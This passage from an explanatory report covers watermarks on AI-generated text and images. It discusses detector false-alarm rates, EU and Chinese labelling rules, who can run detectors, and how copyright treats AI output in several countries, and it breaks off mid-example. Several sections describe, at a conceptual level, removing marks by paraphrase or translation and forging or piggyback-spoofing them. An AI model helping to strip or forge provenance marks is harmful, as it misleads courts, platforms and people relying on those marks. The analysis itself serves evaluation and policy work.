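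In the worst cases, detectors with an advertised false alarm rate of 1 per cent had actual rates above 40 per cent. Dao and colleagues give as examples the trained SynthID detector on Python code and Stable Signature on screenshots of web pages. Stable Signature's designers already knew that the bits it reads from ordinary pictures aren't evenly random, but their correction relies on a sample of natural photographs, which screenshots don't resemble. A key that agrees with the remaining bias will match too many bits on many screenshots. Averaged over keys, Stable Signature flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the screenshots, so a test that reports only the average would miss the problem. Calibrating Tree-Ring's threshold on everyday photographs made it worse on chest X-rays, raising the share of bad keys from about 4 per cent to 40 per cent.

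Calibration can also become less reliable over time. When Dao and colleagues calibrated detectors on web pages from one year and tested them on pages from a later year, the share of bad keys grew with the gap between the years for several methods, and fastest for the trained SynthID detector. It stayed steady for textGrain and the simple SynthID detector.

### A stricter threshold and what it costs

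As a remedy, Dao and colleagues propose requiring much stronger evidence before flagging anything. To hold the overall risk to 1 per cent, they run the detector at a nominal false positive rate of 0.0025 per cent, or one unmarked text in 40,000.

The number comes from an argument about averages. At that setting the false positive rate, averaged over all keys, is at most 0.0025 per cent. If more than one key in 200 had a rate above 0.5 per cent, those keys alone would push the average past 0.0025 per cent (one two-hundredth of 0.5 per cent). So at most one key in 200 can have a rate that high. The chance of having drawn such a key is at most 0.5 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm under any other key is also at most 0.5 per cent. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most the promised 1 per cent. The argument needs no calibration sample, so a change of subject or year doesn't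 affect it. Dao and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions no looser setting gives the same guarantee.

At this threshold no key was bad on any collection, code and chest X-rays included. With long passages of 1,000 tokens the loss in detection was mostly small:

| Method | Detected at a 1% threshold | Detected at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain (rebuilt by the researchers) | 99.9% | 99.9% |
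| Green list | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TextSeal | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Gumbel | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| SynthID-Text, simple detector | 97.8% | 93.4% |

The stricter threshold reduces detection more for short passages because they contain less evidence of the watermark. The detection rates here are well above those of Nemecek and colleagues, partly because the passages are longer and probably also because most of the models in this test were very small, with less predictable wording. The trained SynthID detector can't use the stricter threshold because it has no formula for setting it, and calibrating the detector to the same level would take at least 40,000 sample passages for each key. Mistral's new detector comes with a formula and needs no calibration sample. But a formula that holds for a random key can still fail for a particular one, so an unlucky key would remain a concern.

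It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the detectors that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI run. The companies haven't published the details, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt textGrain from OpenAI's technical report and inferred from Google's paper that Google uses the trained detector. A company could also avoid much of the problem by testing its key on many kinds of text before using it and discarding it if it does badly. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's released detector returns "uncertain" for scores between two thresholds. No company has published how it calibrated the detector it runs.

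### What a flagged passage is worth

Suppose a detector performs exactly as advertised, finding 80 per cent of marked passages and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The chance that a flagged passage is machine-made still depends on what share of the tested passages were marked, so the 1 per cent error rate doesn't mean that a flagged passage is 99 per cent certain to be machine-made.

Suppose the detector flags 80 per cent of passages from the marked model and 1 per cent of all others. If 3,000 of 10,000 passages come from the marked model, the detector flags 2,400 of them and 70 of the other 7,000, so 97 per cent of the flagged passages come from the model. If only 100 of the 10,000 come from the marked model, it flags 80 of them and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 45 per cent of the flagged passages come from the model. A person with a single flagged passage can't tell from the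 result which of the two pools it came from.

The share of flags that are correct can be even lower. If the same detector checked 10,000 passages from 1990s novels, which no present-day model wrote, it would flag about 100, all wrongly. Nearly every flag would be right if it checked newly posted answers on a site full of chatbot text.

A false positive rate that rises above its intended level does much more harm than a few missed watermarks. The trained SynthID detector had a false positive rate of 34 per cent on Python code. At that rate, even in the pool that is 30 per cent machine-made, it flags 2,388 human-written passages along with 2,400 machine-made ones, so a flagged passage is about as likely to be human-written as machine-made.

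The same sums show why the copyright proposal needs the stricter threshold. In the pool that is 1 per cent machine-made, a key with the average rate of one false alarm in 40,000 would wrongly flag about one passage in every four such pools. Even if detection fell to 40 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the flagged passages would be machine-made. But the guarantee is only that almost every key has a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent or less. A key at that limit would flag about 50 human passages along with the 40 marked ones, so the share that is machine-made would again be 45 per cent. A company that wants to vouch for a flagged text therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate of its own key.

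Using several detectors raises the chance of a false positive. Each company's detector finds only its own marks, so checking whether *any* machine wrote a text means trying them all. If ten companies each run a detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag an unmarked text 9.6 per cent of the time. In the pool that is 1 per cent machine-made, only about one flagged passage in thirteen would then be machine-made.

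### Marks on words the model did not write

False evidence can arise by chance, but also because someone put a mark on text that the marked model never wrote. Base-rate calculations don't measure how often this happens, since it depends on who gains from it. A study for the European Commission (2026) of ways to mark text under the AI Act counts how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of a technique's reliability, along with how consistently the technique works across different kinds of text.

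Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026) found in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* that the watermarks most likely to survive rewording are the easiest to forge, while the kind AI companies now use is hard to forge but mostly disappears when someone paraphrases the text. The current kind suits the copyright proposal, which forged marks would harm more than lost ones. A training-data filter would work better with marks that survive rewording, even though they are easier to forge.

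Piggyback spoofing is a cruder way to create false evidence and requires no knowledge of the key. Someone changes a few words in a marked passage, which can be enough to reverse its meaning. Because the company's mark survives light editing, the detector still finds it, and the altered statement appears to come from the company's model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* that this weakness results directly from making marks robust.

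The same result can occur without bad faith. If a person adds 100 tokens of original writing to a marked passage of 400 tokens that scores four standard deviations above chance, the score falls to about 3.6, still comfortably over the threshold. The detector flags the whole text, though a person wrote a fifth of it. Nemecek and colleagues also stress the reverse case, in which a person writes a text and a model then edits it. Such text is partly marked, so a false positive rate computed for unmarked text doesn't apply to it, and few researchers have published error rates for mixtures. Anthropic acknowledges that its mark appears on such text, but nobody outside the company can measure how often.

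Feng and colleagues have a design that would help detect tampering. It puts two marks into every token, each with its own key. The first depends on only a very short stretch of preceding text, as usual, and survives edits. The second depends on all the preceding text, so a single visible change breaks it from that point onwards. The detector reports the text as intact if it finds both marks, and as tampered with if it finds only the first. In tests on 300-token passages from two small open models, the rate of detecting tampering was more than 66 percentage points higher than with the best single mark, and the design was no worse at recognising the model's own text.

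An "intact" verdict would be more useful for the copyright proposal than a plain positive one, because it rules out text added after the model produced its output, as in the case of the 100 added tokens. It would still reveal nothing about the prompt. Google's and OpenAI's detectors don't currently offer such a verdict.

### Losing a mark and getting rid of one

Better engineering can reduce missed watermarks, but a theoretical result limits how far. As Nemecek and colleagues summarise it, anyone who can judge a text's quality and generate rewrites of it can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Feng and colleagues say that strong watermarking is impossible against unbounded rewriting.

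The intuition is that any request has an enormous number of equally good answers. A detector that rarely flags unmarked text must leave nearly all of them unflagged, since nearly all of them are unrelated to the key. Marked answers are therefore a small fraction of the good ones, and someone who keeps moving from one good answer to another will eventually reach an unmarked one. A watermark could only prevent this if most good answers were marked, and then the detector would flag human writing too.

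How much this result matters depends on whether its assumptions hold. It assumes that the person removing the watermark can tell a good rewrite from a poor one, that the rewrites vary enough to get away from the original, and that there is no limit on the number of rounds. It doesn't show that removal takes little effort or that ordinary editing achieves it. Anyone with a tool that rewrites text this well probably already has a capable model that could have written the text without a watermark. The result matters most when the marked model is clearly better than anything else the person can use, but in that case the rewriting tool is also the part of the process most likely to damage the quality.

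Many people want to remove watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues report that after Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, a GitHub program that claimed to remove it gathered more than ten thousand endorsements within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Their review of earlier research supports a position between the users who called the mark trivial to remove and those who called it inescapable. A mark stays detectable after someone changes individual words or mixes marked passages into human writing, as long as enough marked tokens remain. Paraphrasing by a second model weakens it substantially, and translation removes it. How much editing it takes to make a mark undetectable depends on the length of the passage and the detection threshold, which neither group of users had specified.

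Most watermarks that disappear are lost by accident, when a person quotes two sentences from a chatbot's answer, translates a product description, or rewords a draft until it sounds right. A training-data filter misses these texts, but a developer can estimate the loss in advance and reduce it by using longer documents or a lower detection threshold. Deliberate evasion also puts unmarked text into the training data, as when a student disguises a chatbot's essay or a website owner disguises machine-written pages to get them past a search engine. These people aren't trying to affect the next model, though, and the filter misses only the texts they cared enough to disguise.

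Under the copyright proposal, some people would gain from a wrong detection result. Someone who sells machine-written books and wants to stop others from copying them has a motive to have each one reworded to remove the watermark, and the more a book earns, the stronger that motive is. Someone who wants to copy a protected novel would instead want a detector to find a watermark in it. Error rates measured in a laboratory, where nobody gains from a wrong answer, will be too low for texts like these.

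## Which AI output is marked, and who can check it

A detector can find a mark only if a company put one there. Coverage is the share of AI output in circulation that had a mark from the start. It used to depend on each company's choices, but in the European Union it now depends largely on Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act applies to providers, meaning companies that put an AI system on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. A provider whose system generates or alters text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form and give people the means to detect it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that marks its output but offers no detector has not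 complied. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and companies may take cost and the state of the art into account. So a company doesn't necessarily break the law if paraphrasing removes its text mark. Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

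Besides standard editing and minor changes to a user's input, the Act exempts some police uses. The Commission reads these exemptions, and the scope of the duty, in ways that matter for both proposals:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Grammar correction and light polishing | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Translation of a text | Summary of a text |
| Source code, including comments that form part of it | Ordinary prose, even if mixed with human writing |
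| Single words, captions and labels | Longer text for people to read |
| Turning a black-and-white photograph into colour | Removing a person from a photograph so that its meaning changes |
| Messages that only other machines read | Messages that reach people |

The translation exemption leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to filter AI output from training data. A website that uses a model to translate its English articles into thirty other languages doesn't have to mark any of the translations, although the model chose every word. Code is another gap, since developers of coding models want to filter AI output from code as much as from prose.

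Companies may mark more output than the law requires. For example, Claude's mark can appear on text that Claude only translated or proofread, so a mark doesn't show that the text counts as machine-generated under the law.

The Commission adds that Article 50(2) concerns how content was made, not who created it. A label has no bearing on whether a picture infringes copyright, which depends on copyright law alone.

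### The Code of Practice

The Act does not prescribe a technical method for marking AI output. Companies that want a ready-made way to comply can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, released on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts drafted it for the European Commission (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). A company that doesn't sign has to persuade national authorities that its own measures are good enough, and Commission officials warn that each authority will judge this separately.

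According to the Code, no single technique meets all four of the Act's requirements, so signatories put two layers of marking into images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs or Word documents. The first is signed metadata recording that AI made or altered the content, and the second is a hidden watermark. The Code doesn't name a metadata product, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, says only C2PA, the standard behind Content Credentials, fits the description. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text of fewer than 200 tokens needs no mark. A company may also keep records of its output to search for matches, but records alone don't satisfy the Code.

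Signatories must test their marks against ordinary handling, such as screenshots, paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, and against deliberate attempts to remove or copy them. They use their own benchmarks until the field agrees on common ones. During the drafting, WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, asked for public summaries of the test results. The final Code requires signatories to give their documentation to the authorities on request, but not to the public.

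The Code does not discuss using marks to clean training data. It is written for people who come across a piece of content and wonder where it came from.

The figure of about 190 signatories overstates how many companies have promised to mark AI output. The Code has one section for providers of AI systems and another for organisations that publish AI content, which promise visible labels on deepfakes and certain texts. The European Commission lists 95 signatories for the provider section and 192 for the other, with some overlap. Most of the big Western developers have signed the provider section, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, as has the image-generator maker Black Forest Labs. The companies that have not signed it include xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and the well-known image-generator makers Midjourney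 and Stability AI. The Act still binds these companies for any system they offer in the EU.

### Who marks what

Anthropic has joined Google in watermarking text, and does so worldwide. Its watermark covers every Claude model launched since 2 August 2026 and a growing list of older ones. It also applies when customers use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

OpenAI chose a narrower rollout. In October 2026 it announced a watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reported that businesses building on OpenAI's models could choose to switch it on. A month later, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) wrote in a column that it could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

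OpenAI started marking images earlier and marks them more widely. It has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024 and added Google's SynthID watermark to the pixels in May 2026. It extended SynthID to audio in July.

| Developer | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini apps, since 2024 | SynthID in the pixels |
| Anthropic | Worldwide, on supported models | Content Credentials on image files that Claude makes |
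| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers | Content Credentials and SynthID |
| Meta, Microsoft, Mistral | Committed to marking by signing the Code | Committed to marking by signing the Code |
| xAI | No commitment under the Code | No commitment under the Code |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No commitment under the Code; Chinese law requires a visible label | No commitment under the Code; Chinese law requires a visible label and metadata |

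China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must show a visible label on AI-generated content and write a hidden one, including the provider's name or code, into the metadata of the files they produce. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them, so a paragraph copied from a Chinese chatbot usually no longer has its label.

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The act doesn't require marks on text. From January 2027, an amendment bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly hosting generators that omit the disclosures.

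### Why companies held back, and what the law changed

OpenAI had a working text watermark years before it used one. *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of internal documents from April 2023. One survey found that people worldwide favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, however, 69 per cent expected such technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

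In *Watermarking is a No-Go*, published in his newsletter The Batch, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that the first company to mark its text loses customers, even if everyone would be better off with marks. He gave the example of a marketer who wants machine-written pages to rank high in search results. If search engines push AI text down, the marketer will pick a tool whose output nobody can identify. A student with homework to hand in has the same preference. Ng thought that only a company with a near-monopoly could afford to mark its text, and that if one country made marking compulsory, providers elsewhere would ignore the law.

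A law that binds every seller in a market gives companies much of the protection that Ng thought only a monopoly could. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all mark their text in Europe, a European customer can't avoid watermarks by switching between them. Liu and colleagues doubted that regulation would be enough, since it stops at borders and users can run open models at home. But the law does make it easier for developers to filter out their own models' text, as they recommended, because a company that already has to mark its text only needs to run the detector.

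Companies' actions since August give Ng some support. OpenAI marks text by default only where the law requires it. Anthropic's worldwide marking looks like a counterexample, but a company may have practical reasons for marking everywhere. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* mentions an unnamed leading provider that marks its chatbot's text everywhere because it can't yet limit the feature by region. Such marking could shrink once providers can limit it. Ng's prediction about foreign providers is harder to judge so soon after the transition period ended. The Act applies to Chinese and American companies that sell in the EU, but its effect depends on regulators pursuing companies that ignore it.

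### What has no mark

Most of the AI text already on the web predates the watermarks. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its text watermark was announced almost four years later. Nobody can mark text that people have already copied into web pages, and developers train on pages collected over many years. A watermark filter will therefore miss almost all the AI text in pages from 2023.

Some newer text is also unmarked. Claude's answers are now marked whether the user is in Paris or New York, while OpenAI by default marks text for the user in Paris but not the one in New York. Text from products built on OpenAI's models is marked only if the company that built the product chooses to mark it. In the EU, that company is itself a provider with a legal duty to mark under Article 50, but it may be a small firm that doesn't know about the rule.

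The gap that lawmakers discussed most is in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out. To address this, the first draft of the Code, from December 2025, proposed that these developers build marks into the parameters during training, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *EU AI Act* (2025).

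By April 2026 the proposal was at risk of being dropped, and WITNESS urged the drafters to keep it. WITNESS argued that without it, neither the developer who releases an open model nor a person who uses it informally would have any duty. Such users include people who deliberately spread disinformation. WITNESS accepted that building marks into a model is difficult and proposed sharing the work. Developers would mark the model during training, people who adapt it would preserve the mark where they could, and the sites that host models would make sure the mark was still there or add one.

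The final Code only encourages developers of models to build in watermarking, so that companies using those models can comply more easily. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open-source chatbot or image generator offered as a finished system must likewise mark its output, but a bare model is a component, and its developer has no duty under Article 50. A company that turns the model into a product for the EU market has to mark what the product makes, but someone who runs the model at home to produce content for a blog does not.

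### Who can run the detector

Each detector reads only its maker's key, so anyone who wants to check for marks has to get access from each company separately. OpenAI has a public checker for images and audio made with its own tools. If it finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, because the mark may have been lost. Anthropic offers a free public checker for the Content Credentials in Claude's files.

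Text detectors are mostly closed to the public. The Code normally requires a detector open to anyone who might come across the content, but it makes an exception for plain text, on the grounds that text detectors are less reliable and could mislead people. Companies may limit them to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and civil society groups. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for such organisations and for some business customers that have to check their own Claude output.

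Liu and colleagues describe a dilemma over access to detectors. If anyone can query a detector, an attacker can change a text a little at a time until the mark disappears, or use the detector's answers to learn how to forge the mark. If a company decides who gets access, it has to pay for vetting and risks complaints about fairness and competition. The Code favors restricting access until better detectors exist.

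The Code also requires signatories to make their detectors work together to some extent by 2 February 2027, but they can choose how. One option is a standard way to send queries, so that a single tool can pass a text to several companies' detectors and interpret the replies. Another is a shared detector. The third is a signpost, a second mark in the content that anyone can read and that shows which company's detector to use.

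A signpost would help filtering more than the other two options, because a crawler, the program that collects web pages for training, could act on it without access to any detector. It would also reduce the false alarms that add up when someone has to try ten detectors in turn. But an openly documented mark is easier to copy onto other content, so a signpost alone would be poor evidence in a dispute.

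### What a crawler or a court would need

A developer collecting training data needs to check billions of pages for watermarks. It can check for its own models' output because it holds the key, but it needs other companies' cooperation to check for theirs, and the Code doesn't include rival AI developers among the expert users it names. The Code also encourages companies to limit how many queries a user can send, to make attacks harder. But it gives regulators, researchers, universities and the media free, unlimited use, so a university assembling an open collection of text might have a better claim to access than a commercial laboratory. Commercial developers could still agree to check each other's data, since the Code doesn't forbid it.

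Images are easier to check in one respect, because any crawler can read their Content Credentials without permission if the file still has them. But the credentials often exceed 10 kilobytes, and many image-hosting services strip out large blocks of metadata to save space, according to a study for the Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026). The Code encourages platforms to preserve metadata marks but doesn't oblige them to.

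A court has only one text to check. It would need to know which company's detector to use, whether that company was marking text when the work appeared, and how often its key wrongly flags similar writing. The Code helps with part of this. On request, a signatory must supply the detection result in a digitally signed form, with a timestamp and a fingerprint of the exact text, so that neither side can later dispute what was checked. A company that replaces its detector must ensure the new one still reads old marks, and a company that closes down must leave its detector with the authorities. These last two requirements may matter because copyright disputes can arise decades after publication.

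For a picture, the court itself could check the signature on a Content Credential. Fritz warns that the signature shows who signed the credential's statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement was true, because the standard doesn't require anyone to verify it.

A court will not be able to identify the person who used the AI from either kind of mark. The Commission says companies should not process information about the creator of the content in order to mark it. Evidence of what a person contributed has to come from that person's files or from the company's account records.

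## When AI output is protected by copyright and when it is not

In the United States, only a person can be an author, so a text has no copyright if a machine made every creative choice in it. A watermark on such a text would correctly signal that anyone may copy it. But people also use the same models to correct punctuation, revise drafts and write whole books in stages, and they hold copyright in much of the result.

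### The American rule

The Copyright Act of 1976 covers "original works of authorship" but doesn't define "author". Every American court that has considered the question has taken the word to mean a human being. In a 2026 court brief, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. Copyright Office cites cases in which judges refused to treat nature, divine beings or a monkey as an author. The monkey had taken a photograph of itself, and the nature case concerned a wildflower garden in Chicago.

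Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested the rule in 2019 by applying to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, an account of the case by the law firm Sterne Kessler, he described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" and named his software, the Creativity Machine, as the only author. He listed himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The judges pointed out that American copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to the author's widow or children, rules that make no sense for a machine.

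On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. That ended the case without endorsing the lower court's reasoning, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up human authorship in a later case.

Because Thaler said that no person had contributed to the picture, the courts never had to decide how much a person must contribute. The U.S. Copyright Office addressed that question in January 2025. According to *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright covers AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. According to Mayer Brown's (2026) summary of the report, the Office treats prompts as instructions that convey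 unprotected ideas, and finds that current systems don't give users enough control over the result.

The report illustrates this with a prompt for a photograph of a cat in a robe and spectacles, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The user specified the fog, lighting and framing but left the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression to the model. The output also included a human hand holding the newspaper, which the user had not requested. A one-line request for a story leaves even more to the model, including the names, the events, their order and every sentence.

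### A picture that took 624 prompts

Jason Allen is asking a federal court in Colorado to decide whether extensive prompting can make someone an author. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. By his own account, he entered prompts into the image generator Midjourney at least 624 times. Each attempt returned four pictures, so he had about 2,500 to choose from. He picked one, had Midjourney make variations on it, chose one of those, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

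The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that Allen may own his retouching but says he did not create the underlying Midjourney picture. It relies on older cases about people who paid others to make something. A woman who told programmers what her company needed was not an author of their program. A builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings was not an author of the drawings. In a third case, a man had collected maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them. The court held that he could be the author because the firm only carried out his instructions.

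The parties disagree about whether an image model is closer to the printing firm or to the programmers. The Office argues that Midjourney doesn't treat a prompt as a direct instruction, and that much of each picture depends on the training data and on the random noise the generator starts from. It takes Allen's hundreds of attempts as a sign that he could not control the result. His effort doesn't help him either, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that hard work without creativity is not enough for copyright.

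Allen argues that the Office applied the wrong legal standard, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The law on photographs supports him to some extent. In 1884 the Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had recorded it, because he had chosen the pose, the costume and the light. Allen had less direct control over his image, since Midjourney filled in whatever his prompts left open. But a sports photographer who takes 600 frames and publishes one doesn't arrange the players, and still owns the copyright in the picture.

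The case was still pending in July 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) treats it as a possible source of guidance on how far a person can own a work made with AI. If Allen wins, some pictures made by prompting alone will have copyright owners, and a watermark on one of them would mislead anyone who took it as permission to copy. If he loses, the finished picture may still contain his retouching, so it may not be free of copyright.

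### Where a person's rights return

The January 2025 report describes several ways in which a person can hold copyright in something a model produced.

If someone puts an existing drawing or piece of writing into a model and it remains perceptible in the output, the copyright in it continues. The U.S. Copyright Office registered a picture called *Rose Enigma*, which an artist made by feeding a hand-drawn image into a generator. The registration covered the lines of the drawing that were still visible, but not what the generator had added. Similarly, if a user pastes in three pages of their own notes and asks for an article, the user's copyright continues in any whole sentences from the notes that reappear in it.

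A person can also choose and arrange what the model makes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) describes a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose author wrote the text and used Midjourney to make the pictures. The Office decided that the book as a whole was copyrightable but the individual pictures were not. Someone could therefore copy a single picture from the comic, but copying the book would infringe.

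The registration of *A Single Piece of American Cheese* went further, because the picture's protected part contained no human drawing or writing. Kent Keirsey, the head of the image-software company Invoke, started from a generated picture, selected one region after another and had a model fill each with something new, keeping the results he liked. He did this about 35 times. The Office first refused to register the picture, but did so on 30 January 2025 after he sent further evidence, including a time-lapse video of the work. The registration covers his "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of machine-made material.

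This registration is a direct counterexample to the copyright proposal. A model made every fragment of Keirsey's picture, yet the picture has a copyright owner. If the software had watermarked its output, a detector could have correctly found the mark all over the picture.

The third way is to change the output afterwards, as Allen did in Photoshop. The Office's examiner agreed that his final artwork showed new creative authorship and offered to register it if he limited his claim to that authorship. Allen declined, which led to the lawsuit.

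Copyrighted works that include AI-generated material are no longer rare. By January 2025 the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of them, and in April 2026 its head, Shira Perlmutter, put the number at more than 6,000 (Schliep, 2026, *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*). That is few compared with the half-million applications the Office examines each year. But American copyright begins when someone creates a work, without any registration, so there must be many more such works that nobody has registered.

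### Saying which parts the machine made

Applicants must disclose AI-generated material to the Copyright Office and exclude it from their claim, unless the amount is trivial. The Copyright Alliance's *Three Takeaways When Registering Your Copyright in an AI-Assisted Work* gives brief quotes and short phrases as examples of trivial amounts. Applicants must also use the Office's standard form, because the simpler ones have no space for the exclusion. The wording can be short. For ordinary works that build on older material, it is enough to describe the claimed part as, for example, "new artwork" and the rest as "some preexisting material."

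The duty to exclude material from a copyright claim also applies to works made without AI. A translator excludes the original novel, and a musician excludes a borrowed sample. The law firm Finnegan warns that an applicant who fails to disclose AI material risks losing the registration.

A record of this kind comes much closer than a watermark to what the copyright proposal needs, because it separates the person's contribution from the machine's. A reader could look up a comic book and learn that its author claims the text and the arrangement but not the pictures. But the record depends on the applicant's honesty and exists only for registered works. Allen's first application didn't mention AI, and the Office learned about his use of it from news coverage of his prize.

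### The answer depends on the country

A watermark stays the same when a text is copied in another country, but each country applies its own copyright law to copying within its territory.

In the United Kingdom, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generated without a human author. It treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. The copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made, instead of the usual term of the author's life plus 70 years, and it doesn't include the right to be named as the author.

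It's unclear who makes the arrangements when a user types a prompt into a company's model. In the best-known case, from 2006, the High Court held that the programmer of an arcade pool game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. By analogy, the AI company might be the author of a chatbot's story. But a user who asks for a particular story does more to create it than a player does to create the images by aiming a cue, so a court could well decide that the user is the author.

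It is also unclear whether section 9(3) still works. British copyright covers only original works, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal confirmed that a work is original if it is its author's own intellectual creation. A story without a human author is unlikely to meet that test. Section 9(3) could be read as an exception to it, but no court has settled the point. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government favoured abolishing the protection unless respondents showed that it had benefits. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then gave ministers nine months to report to Parliament on copyright and AI. The section remains law unless Parliament repeals it.

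Ukraine avoided the problem of originality by creating a separate right. Its copyright law, in force since 1 January 2023, covers "non-original objects", which a computer program generates without a person's direct participation. The right belongs to whoever owns or licenses the program, and lasts 25 years. This law is the clearest obstacle to the copyright proposal because it protects text that an American court would leave free of copyright. In Ukraine, proof that a machine wrote a story on its own would help to show that someone has rights in it.

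Chinese courts have reached different outcomes depending on the evidence. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu*, a dispute over a picture of a young woman that Li had made with the image model Stable Diffusion. Liu had removed the visible watermark identifying Li's account and used the picture to illustrate an online article. The court treated the model as a tool and held that Li was the author, because Li had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them until the result was right. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

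Later Chinese claimants have had mixed results. A court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon. The picture's maker had revised prompts in Midjourney and then edited the result in Photoshop. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the designer couldn't show enough creative choice behind them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim from a user who had kept no record of how a picture was made, and it did not accept a re-enactment made afterwards. Similar pictures with the same kind of watermark can therefore differ in copyright status, depending on what records their makers kept.

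The European Union has no statute on who owns AI output. Its Court of Justice requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation, which means that a person made free and creative choices that show in the result. In a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, the court gave the choice of background, pose, lighting and framing as examples. National courts apply this test to AI output. In October 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague ruled against a man who claimed authorship of a picture of hands signing a contract, which the image generator DALL-E had made for his website. The court found that the picture wasn't the product of a person's creative activity and that he hadn't proved the prompt was his.

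| Place | A story from one short prompt | A text that a person directed and rearranged |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No copyright | Copyright in the person's own passages, selection and arrangement |
| European Union | No copyright | Copyright where the person's free and creative choices show |
| China | Probably no copyright | Copyright if the person can prove the choices |
| United Kingdom | Perhaps 50 years of copyright | Ordinary copyright in the person's creative contribution |
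| Ukraine | A special right for 25 years | Ordinary copyright in the person's creative contribution |

### Four marked texts

Suppose Claude's detector works perfectly and finds the watermark in four texts.

A user types "write me a ghost story set in a lighthouse" and publishes the 3,000 words Claude writes. The watermark is strong because Claude had great freedom in choosing the words. Under American law, the user contributed an idea, and nobody owns Claude's wording unless Claude copied passages from someone else. The copyright proposal gets this case right, but we know that only because we were told there was one prompt. The detector shows that Claude chose many of the words, not how much the user contributed.

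Suppose a student writes a 1,000-word essay and asks Claude to proofread it and make the style smoother, and Claude rewords many of the sentences. Proofreading alone often leaves a watermark too faint to detect.

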